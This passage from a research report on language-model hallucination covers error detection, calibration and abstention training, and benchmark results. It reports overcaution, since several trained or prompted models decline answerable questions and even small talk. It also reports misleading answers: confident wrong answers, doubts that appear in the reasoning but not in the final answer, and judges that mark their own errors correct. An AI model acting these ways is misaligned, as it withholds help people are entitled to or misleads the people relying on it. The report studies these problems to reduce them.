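- "AES uses a key to transform 128-bit blocks": 0.98
- "AES is a block cipher": 0.30

The first two claims together imply the third, so its probability should be at least 0.95 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.93. The model is therefore inconsistent, even if it passes the negation check by giving "AES is not a block cipher" a probability of 0.70. The tester can also ask which of AES, Triple-DES, ChaCha20 and RC4 are block ciphers; the correct answer is AES and Triple-DES.

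If the model's answers about related facts are correct but conflict with its direct answer, the direct answer is more likely to be the mistake. But a model that misunderstands the term "block cipher" may reject the first claim, and its answers will then be consistent but wrong. The test can also flag a correct direct answer. For example, a model may classify AES correctly but confuse key size with block size and answer that AES-256 has 256-bit blocks.

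Li and colleagues tested simple links of this kind. For example, a sentence that contradicts another can't also be neutral towards it, so "not neutral" should be at least as probable as "contradiction". Qwen's token probabilities broke such rules by more than 0.05 in 14.5% of checks, and Jev's did in 8.4%. Each question also had exactly one right label out of three, so the probabilities of the three labels should add up to 1, but on average Qwen's added up to 0.71 and Jev's to 1.14. These results don't show how well such violations would predict factual errors.

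### Asking the model to review its answer

Self-review takes one extra call to the model. The tester gives the model the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability the model assigns to "True". Kadavath and colleagues used this method in the calibration tests described earlier. In the comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, its average AUROC was 0.698, well below that of semantic entropy.

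Self-review is better than resampling at detecting errors that a model repeats every time. Tan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 for self-review on these self-consistent errors and 0.67 to 0.85 on the others. So a model sometimes gives a low probability to an answer that it produces every time. For AES, though, asking whether the answer "no" is true is almost the same as asking the original question again, so a model with a stable false belief would probably judge "no" to be true.

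Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested whether training a separate checker helps. Qwen3-14B answered factual questions, and the system showed an answer only if the estimated chance that the answer was right was above a threshold. They compared estimates from the original model's self-review, adjusted for calibration, with estimates from a copy of the model trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong.

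On trivia questions, the trained checker raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Correct answers rose from about 16% to 26% of all questions, while wrong ones stayed at about 4.5%. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the checker beat self-review but scored worse than a system that never answered, because each wrong answer lost points. So a checker that works on one set of questions may not be good enough on another.

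### Asking a second model

A second model may not have learned the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) turned this into a detector in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. The detector measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning from those of several other models. If one model always answers that AES is not a block cipher, and three of four others always answer that it is, the first model's disagreement with itself is 0, but its average disagreement with the others is 0.75.

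Most of the tests used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and took two answers from each, to match the total when sampling ten answers from one model. In the 5% of cases where a model's own answers varied least, disagreement with the other models was clearly higher when the answer was wrong. On SimpleQA, the method raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

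Measuring disagreement can also penalise a correct answer that the other models don't know. Hamidieh and colleagues found that their measure of disagreement worked best when the models tended to get the same questions right and worst when each was good at different ones. Most models should know a widely known fact, such as that AES is a block cipher, so it should be easy to notice when one model denies it.

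Two models may make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors.

This figure is compatible with the 9.6% from Tan and colleagues. Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% also covers questions that the second model got right or answered inconsistently. Two models that both get a yes/no question wrong always agree, so the relevant measure for such questions is how often both are wrong.

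Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both accept a false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Suppose each model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for the models' outputs, both would accept it 3.25% of the time. The second model then catches about two thirds of the first model's errors, compared with nine tenths if their errors were independent.

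Choosing a second model from a different family helped little. When Gorbett and colleagues used probes to judge claims, the correlation between models fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second model is therefore a better choice than one that is merely from a different family.

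They also combined the second model with a check on opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It can't catch two models that both reject "AES is a block cipher" and accept "AES is not a block cipher", because those answers are as consistent as correct ones would be.

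Shared errors also affect grading. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate less accurate models, partly because they mark their own mistakes as correct. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that although Jev is a different kind of model, language models repeated nearly all of its confident grading errors, even at high reasoning effort.

### Checking a source

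A reliable source can expose an error that every available model makes. The system first writes the answer as a full claim, such as "AES is not a block cipher". It then finds a relevant passage and decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The NIST standard defines AES as a symmetric block cipher, which contradicts this claim. A person can check this claim against the standard faster than a program can collect ten samples.

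A system can also retrieve passages and add them to the prompt before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Farquhar and colleagues left out the passages that came with their questions because models given the passages made too few errors to study. They give no figure for the improvement, but it was evidently large.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports improvements of up to 15.2% on false claims over earlier fact-checkers based on language models. The system uses the model's certainty and the consistency of its reasoning to guide retrieval. This reduces the number of searches, but the system could miss the same consistently repeated errors that resampling misses. If the model is certain and consistent in a false belief about AES, the system might skip the search and never check the belief against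 the standard that contradicts it.

Having the right document in the prompt doesn't guarantee a faithful answer. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* lists safer refusal when evidence is missing as a benefit of retrieval. Pawar and colleagues tested this with 30 sets of five questions about long regulatory and financial documents. Each prompt included the full document and told the model to write "Not provided in context" if the answer wasn't there, as was the case for the fifth question in each set. One such question asked for a company's total revenue in 2003, although the filing was about 2023. All of the graded responses from Llama 3.3 70B counted as hallucinated.

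Comparing an answer with sources can also go wrong. Claude used web searches to assign labels for Obeso and colleagues, and a human reviewer disagreed with some of those labels. A search about AES might return the chip manual with the instruction to "disable block cipher mode", or a page about AES-GCM, which is not itself a block cipher. A checker that counts matching phrases could then support the claim that AES is not a block cipher. The checker needs to prefer the standard to secondary sources and confirm that the passage is about AES itself.

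### Methods and diagnoses

The table shows how each method applies when a model wrongly says that AES is not a block cipher. Entries marked E are based on experiments, none of which used the AES question, and entries marked R are based on reasoning. The call counts exclude the user's first answer and any calls needed to group answers by meaning.

| Method | Unstable guess | Stable false belief | Overridden knowledge | Extra model calls |
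|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same wording | Usually catches it (E) | Misses it (E) | Misses it if the answer doesn't vary (E) | About 10 |
| Repeat with different wordings | Usually catches it (R) | Misses it (R) | Catches it if some wordings avoid the cause (R) | About 10 |
| Claim and negation | Misses it if the probabilities add up to 1 (R) | Misses a consistent reversal (E) | Catches it if only one wording triggers the error (R) | 2 |
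| Confidence in alternatives (DINCO) | Lowers confidence if samples or ratings conflict (R) | Misses it if the alternatives get low ratings (R) | Catches it if the separate ratings avoid the cause (R) | About 10 |
| Linked facts | May catch it (R) | Catches it only if the related facts are right (R) | Usually catches it (R) | 3 to 5 |
| Self-review | Catches some cases (E) | Catches few cases (E) | May catch it in a new conversation (R) | 1 |
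| Second model | Catches it if the second model has the fact (R) | Catches it unless both models share the error (E) | Catches it unless the wording misleads both (R) | 1, or about 8 for a group of models |
| Source check | Catches it if the source is right and the comparison correct (R) | The same (R) | The same (R) | 1, plus a search |

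## Training models to state uncertainty or abstain

Developers can train or instruct a model to flag doubtful answers or decline to give them, instead of relying on a user or another system to detect errors afterwards. Small open models have learned to do both. The improvement is usually smaller on new subjects, and models that learn to decline often withhold correct answers.

### A score that rewards honest confidence

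To train a model to state its confidence, developers need a score that it can't improve by exaggerating. The Brier score, introduced earlier as a way to compare models, meets this requirement. If a model states a confidence of *q*, its penalty is (1 − *q*)² when the answer is right and *q*² when it is wrong. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

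The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the last term. The term before it is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model gets the lowest penalty by stating its confidence honestly.

Suppose the invented AES model answers yes with a 0.7 chance of being right, meaning that 70% of the answers it can't tell apart from this one are right. The table shows the average penalty for four stated confidences. For comparison, it also shows a simpler penalty, the distance between the confidence and the outcome.

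| Stated confidence | Brier penalty | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.42 |
| 95% | 0.273 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.300 | 0.30 |

A model scored on the plain distance between its stated probability and the outcome does best by claiming to be certain. Statisticians call a score proper if reporting the true probability gives the best average result, as it does under the Brier score.

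### Adding the score to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with the usual reward for a right answer. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), a reply earns

*R* = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states its confidence honestly, its average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². The invented model therefore earns 0.49 for "yes, 70%" and 0.09 for "no, 30%". This reward favours both the likelier answer and the honest number.

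The reward for correctness is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, "yes, 70%" and "no, 30%" both receive an average penalty of 0.21 if the stated probabilities are accurate, while "AES is a kind of cheese, 0%" receives none. Some proper scores cannot replace the Brier score, even with the reward for correctness. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is worse than the 0 the model would get for deliberate nonsense.

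Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both, one or neither of the two needed to answer it. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then analyzed its uncertainty, and finally stated its confidence. The table compares the trained model with the base model, with a model rewarded only for right answers, and with that same answer-rewarded model plus a separate classifier that estimates confidence. ECE is the expected calibration error.

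| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Uncertainty is unusually easy to detect in this dataset because the model can detect when a paragraph is missing. But discrimination also improved on the other datasets, which include plain trivia questions, so the model had learned more than that cue. Its calibration error on those datasets was still large. An error of 0.21 could come from a model that is right 56% of the time and states an average confidence of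 77%.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from the uncertainty analysis. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis.

The model could still contradict itself confidently. Damani and colleagues sampled several replies to each question and added up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer. The total should be at most 100%. It was close to 100% on HotpotQA but higher on other datasets. A model asked whether AES is a block cipher has the same problem if it answers "yes, 80%" in one conversation and "no, 70%" in another, because the two total 150%.

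In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Training the model on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis before RLCR lowered the error to 0.08, but it also reduced accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the model forgot things it had learned.

### Getting models to try low confidence

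Reinforcement learning can only reward replies that a model produces. Wang and colleagues found that three small models almost never stated a confidence below 50%. If a model does so in 1% of its replies, and training samples eight replies per question, such a low value appears on only about 8% of questions. The model therefore has few chances to learn that stating low confidence would have scored better.

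The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of training on examples before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the researchers replace the confidence stated in each reply with a target. The target is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the reply is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average across all 50 is the true 60%. The researchers then pick equal numbers of replies for each target. The model learns its confidence from all of these replies but its reasoning only from the right ones, so it isn't trained to repeat its mistakes.

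They tested Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics datasets and eight on other subjects. With RLCR alone, the calibration error was 0.145 on mathematics and 0.312 on the other subjects. Applying CalibSFT before RLCR lowered these to 0.086 and 0.182 and raised accuracy by nearly two points on both. On mathematics, the AUROC was 0.72 for the original model, 0.82 with RLCR alone, and 0.86 with both methods. RLCR alone therefore improved discrimination here, although discrimination had stayed flat in the training run described earlier. The persistent clustering of confidence at high values limits what RLCR can do, but RLCR can still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

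A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state separate confidences in its reasoning and its answer. It penalises a gap between the two when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. The table shows results for two models trained on mathematics. Accuracy and AUROC are for mathematics, and the last column is the calibration error on other subjects.

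| Training | Qwen3-8B accuracy | AUROC | ECE, other subjects | Llama-8B accuracy | AUROC | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 66.6% | 0.66 | 0.48 | 59.5% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 66.0% | 0.76 | 0.22 | 52.1% | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.83 | 0.17 | 56.7% | 0.81 | 0.19 |

RLCR lowered the Llama model's accuracy by more than seven points, so the loss isn't always as small as Damani and colleagues measured. RL-ARC recovered more than half of the lost points.

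The extra penalties also make the reward no longer strictly proper. If both had a weight of 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right would maximize its expected reward by stating about 58% confidence. Lee and Lee treat the weights as adjustable, and smaller weights would cause less distortion. Some of the improvement may still come from a general push towards lower confidence, which helps models that start out overconfident.

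*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) instead calculates separate learning signals for reasoning and confidence, so that improving one need not worsen the other. It checks the stated confidence partly against the success rate across a group of replies to the same question, much as CalibSFT does.

These methods still tend to transfer poorly to new subjects. *CalibraRL* (2026), which trains models to answer from retrieved documents, reports lower calibration error on all three of its question sets. But when the researchers trained on one set and tested on another, the results depended on the pair.

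### Training a model to decline

A model can also learn when not to answer, instead of attaching a number to every answer. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. Under the penalty rule described earlier, declining has the higher expected score when the chance of being right is below 50%. Training compares several replies to the same question. If some are wrong and the rest are "I don't know", a reward for correctness alone scores them all the same, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. The three-level reward scores "I don't know" above the wrong answers, which trains the model towards declining.

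Terven and colleagues, who trained the checker described in the previous section, also tried to train the answering model itself to decline when its confidence was too low. They gave Qwen3-14B a confidence threshold *t* with each question and scored it 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for declining. They tested four variants of the training, each with three random seeds, on 504 questions from TriviaQA. The table shows the average results per 100 test questions at two thresholds not used in training, 65% and 85%.

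| System | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45 | 34 | 21 |
| Best of the four trained variants | 22 | 6 | 72 |
| Original model with trained checker | 26 | 4 | 69 |

Training removed most of the wrong answers but also more than half of the right ones. The checker removed more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones, although it learned from all 2,000 training questions. The differences between the four variants were inconclusive because they changed direction from seed to seed.

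The threshold stated in the question also had little effect on the trained models. Raising it from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions they answered by only about two percentage points. The reduction was also about two points for a variant whose reward did not depend on the threshold.

One reason may be the same lack of variety that Wang and colleagues found. If all eight replies in a group give an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their rewards by the same amount, so the comparison between them doesn't change. The model can learn directly from that reduction only when at least one reply in the group declines to answer.

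The grader also made mistakes because it required an exact match with a listed answer. In a human review of 150 replies, 40 that the grader had marked wrong were correct. Training with such a grader may teach a model to withhold correct answers.

Other researchers have had similar trouble with thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds, and proposes a new one that trains them to adjust. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports more success. Its models abstained more as the threshold rose on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems. They made no errors at a threshold of 100%, but a model that declined every question would also make none.

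### Changing only the instructions

Users of commercial models usually can't retrain them, but they can change the prompt. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines three additions to the prompt: a request for a confidence with each answer, the points for each outcome, and principles such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" scores 0.4. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 70%, the point at which the invented AES model would break even.

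They tested the prompt on PopQA, a set of questions, many about obscure facts. After each "I don't know", they asked the model for its best guess, to see whether it had withheld a correct answer. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini per 100 questions.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| "Say I don't know if uncertain" | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
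| Cutoff on stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 44 |

The simple instruction to admit uncertainty removed nearly 90% of the errors but also about half of the right answers. It made Llama 3 8B decline 99.8% of the questions. I-CALM avoided this extreme, but with GPT-5 mini it did slightly worse than asking the model to rate its confidence and discarding the lowest-rated answers. It beat that method with Llama and, by a small margin, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. I-CALM also made GPT-5 mini's stated confidence better calibrated.

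Announcing how answers will be scored seems to make a model more cautious in general, but the model doesn't seem to calculate with the points, so a user can't rely on them to set a precise confidence threshold. In one test, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100. A model maximising its score should then have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but the share of answers that were wrong hardly changed (42% before and 43% after). In another test, they raised the reward for "I don't know" to 40 points, so that abstaining was always the better choice, yet the model still gave about two thirds of the right answers it had.

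*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) adds an automatic gate to the instruction. The gate averages three scores between 0 and 1: agreement among three sampled answers, overlap with the answer to a reworded question, and the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. It blocks the answer if the average is below 0.45.

The main test had only 50 questions, ten of each of five types, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The combined system handled 96–98% of the questions correctly, but it declined one of the ten answerable questions with each of the two newer models. When two supplied sources disagreed, the gate alone let through seven of ten unjustified answers from each of those models because they consistently followed one source, while the instruction caught all seven.

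If a user asks about AES without supplying a document, the third score is 0. If the model then answers "no" every time under both wordings, the average is 2/3 and the denial passes the gate.

A second test removed all supporting text from 100 questions and counted any answer as a hallucination, so even a correct answer such as "Yes, AES is a block cipher" would count as one. The gate blocked 98–100% of answers. This shows that it can block answers when there is no supporting text, but the test did not measure whether it can tell false answers from true ones.

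### Reasoning models and questions without an answer

A model is right to decline a question that has no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others omit something essential, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. A model counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem.

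AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less often when they should have, even in mathematics and science, which their training emphasised. When the researchers gave one of them, s1.1, more room to reason, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. Its written reasoning often contained doubts that didn't appear in the final answer. Sometimes a model invented a number that was missing from the question and carried on.

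A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many unnecessary refusals. The language model that graded the replies agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same weakness in newer models. It compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions. The reasoning models' ability to abstain lagged further behind their ability to answer, and they wrote long chains of reasoning when they should have stopped. Rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention on underspecified tasks.

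These models may already detect when a problem is missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. If so, a little training should be enough to make them use that signal when they reply. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), ten training steps on a single unanswerable problem changed when reasoning models from the Qwen3 family abstained, including on other kinds of question. This supports the idea that the signal was already there, because one problem can hardly have taught the models to recognise missing information in general.

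*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on facts too recent for them to have learned. The test has 300 questions about items added to the game *Minecraft* after a cutoff date, and 700 answerable ones about older features. When models had no access to documents, enabling reasoning made 8 of 13 significantly less likely to admit that they lacked the answer, and none more likely. When they could consult an older version of the game's wiki, the effect varied.

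Many of the lost admissions of ignorance became false denials. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that it gives none because no such item exists. The item does exist, and it gives four points. This is the failure in these studies most similar to the flat denial about AES, since the model treats something it can't confirm as false. Thakur and colleagues report that the result on whether reasoning "harms abstention" changes if denials count as abstentions.

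The *Minecraft* test also included three models trained to abstain. One was Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to decline and explain what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports better abstention on two benchmarks that weren't part of its training. In the *Minecraft* test, all three models declined more of the unanswerable questions, but also more of the answerable ones. Trust-Align 3B correctly declined 89% of the unanswerable questions, up from 36% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. Other models already offered similar trade-offs between caution and usefulness, so the training had made these models more cautious but not much better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

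Excessive abstention can spread beyond factual questions. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) pushed models' internal activity towards abstention. This worked on questions that called for abstention, but the models also declined to engage with 64–90% of small talk, up from 8–14%. When greeted with "Hey man, what's up?", a Llama model replied that there was no prior conversation or context.

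### What training could do for the AES error

None of these experiments used the AES question, so the following are predictions. They depend on which of the three diagnoses applies.

An unstable guess is the most promising case, because the model's probabilities already reflect the doubt. RLCR would push the invented model towards "yes, 70%", since "no" earns a lower reward even when given with accurate confidence. The user would get the right answer with a suitable warning. Training the model to decline when its confidence is below 75% would also prevent the denial, but it would lose the right answers too.

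This training is less certain to help when the model knows the right answer but something in the prompt overrides it. For example, a model might deny that AES is a block cipher because the user mentioned a professor. If it then writes an analysis of its answer, it may recall that AES encrypts 128-bit blocks and lower its confidence. But training on ordinary trivia and mathematics gives it little practice with misleading questions. Developers would probably need to include misleading questions alongside neutral versions of them, and reward the model for giving the same correct answer to both.

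Calibration training can do very little about a stable false belief. Suppose a model states 99% confidence on 100 familiar-looking questions and gets 95 of them right, and the AES question is among the five it gets wrong. If nothing distinguishes those five from the rest, the best possible training lowers its confidence to 95% on all 100. The model would then be perfectly calibrated on these questions and would still tell the user, with 95% confidence, that AES is not a block cipher. If the training data included the AES question itself, the reward for correctness could teach the model that AES is a block cipher, but this is different from teaching it to doubt its answer. Correcting the error requires giving the model the fact, either through further training on accurate text or by including a source such as the NIST standard in the prompt.

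## Confident errors in released models and how users judge them

Outsiders usually can't find out how far a company has trained its models to admit ignorance, but they can ask the released models hard questions and count the errors. The best models of late 2026 answer far more obscure questions correctly than those of a year earlier. When they don't know the answer, some still give a wrong one more than half the time, while others nearly always decline to answer. We have less evidence on how well readers notice the remaining errors, and most of it comes from older models or small groups of people.

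### What the tests count

SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions used in several experiments above, has three grades for responses: right, wrong and not attempted. Kalai and colleagues quote SimpleQA results from the GPT-5 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for the two models contrasted earlier. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, while its more cautious successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong. In their post, they don't say whether the models could search the web, but accuracy this low suggests they couldn't.

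SimpleQA dates from 2024, and the testing company Artificial Analysis has since built a harder test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded any that were ambiguous or depended on the source's wording. One asks which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case, and another asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy.

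The models get no documents or tools, so they can't search. The prompt tells them to reply with just the answer, and to say clearly if they don't know it, because that is better than getting it wrong. Most people don't add such an instruction to their questions, so the test encourages abstention more than ordinary use does.

A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Partially correct" covers answers at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 when the exact figure is 24.8. A hedged guess counts as not attempted; the example in the grader's instructions is a response that admits to not knowing who proposed the fake barns but offers two possible names. The test therefore counts a mistake only when the model presents it as its answer, which fits the definition of hallucination as a confident error.

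The grading isn't perfect. The instructions require numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, but they also accept 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73. Jackson and colleagues chose their grader because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives. Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several of its tests, including this one, in August and reported that more robust grading raised scores slightly.

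### A more accurate model with a higher hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis publishes three figures for each model. If *c* answers are correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect, and the model abstains on *a* questions, they are

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 · (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Because it excludes correct answers, it differs from how often the model is wrong across all questions. The difference shows in an example with two hypothetical models that each receive 100 questions and give no partial answers.

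| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 18 |
| Declined | 8 | 42 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 18% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 13% | 31% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 30% |

Model A is right twice as often and makes fewer mistakes, yet its hallucination rate is twice as high. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the middle percentage, and model A is much better by that measure. The last percentage indicates what a model tends to do when it lacks an answer, and model A tends to make one up.

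Even for that purpose the figure is awkward, because the two models are compared on different questions. Model A's rate is based on the 20 questions it failed, and model B's on the 60 it failed. The 20 may include a larger share of questions with a tempting wrong answer.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. If model A correctly answered one of the eight questions it declined, it would have 81 right, 12 wrong and 7 declined, and its hallucination rate would rise from 60% to 63%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the company's widely used overall index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. The extra correct answer would therefore lower the test's contribution to model A's index score from 10.00 points to 9.94.

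That is a small flaw in a scoring system that otherwise addresses the complaint that leaderboards reward guessing. Replacing a wrong answer with a correct one still improves both parts of the score.

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini gave a wrong answer to 75% of all questions, compared with 26% for its gpt-5-thinking-mini. The gap is wider on the second measure, which counts only the questions a model didn't get right. Of those, o4-mini gave a wrong answer to 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini to 33%.

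### Results from late 2025 to late 2026

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. The others were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly, according to *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. Most models tried to answer nearly every question, even though they were instructed to admit when they didn't know. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

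In October 2026 the company replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The difference is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. It partially answered or declined the other 9%, so its hallucination rate is roughly 57%.

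The table compares this result with earlier ones. All the results come from runs without search, and most of the figures for wrong answers are calculated from the other published numbers.

| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Original | 39% | 49% | 81% |
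| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Version 1.1 | 79% | 12% | about 57% |

On a harder set of questions, Fable 5.2 gave half as many wrong answers as Fable 5.1. Its hallucination rate fell much less, because the number of questions it failed to answer correctly fell too. Fable 5.2 makes about half as many errors as Claude 4.5 Haiku did but has more than twice its hallucination rate. The difference is similar to the one between models A and B, except that Fable 5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku were tested on different sets of questions.

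In the configurations that Artificial Analysis tests, the Fable models' results include some answers from another model. For Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had answered 9% of the questions. The company also attributed Fable 5's record score to its accuracy rather than to a low rate of hallucination.

In Artificial Analysis' last results on the original questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with a net score of 44, one point above Fable 5.1. It gave slightly fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1 but also fewer wrong ones. It was not among the three most accurate configurations, so it got at most about 65% right and, given its net score, at most about 21% or 22% wrong.

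Google's Gemini 4 models are even more cautious. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest that Artificial Analysis lists. Because that rate is calculated over only some of the questions, their wrong answers make up at most 4% of the total. Neither model has one of the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Since so few errors are subtracted from their scores, their accuracy is at most about 66%, so they must have declined or only partly answered at least a third of the questions.

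Which behaviour is better depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose Argon got 50% right and 2% wrong, which is a guess within those limits. Fable 5.2 would score higher as long as the penalty for a wrong answer was less than 2.9 times the credit for a right one, and Argon would score higher if the penalty was larger. A person drafting quiz questions might prefer Fable, while a pharmacist checking a dose might prefer Argon.

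Newer models aren't always more cautious. Claude Opus 5 scored seven points higher on the test than Opus 4.8, but according to The Decoder, its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answers more often when it is uncertain. The score and the hallucination rate can both rise like this only if accuracy also rises.

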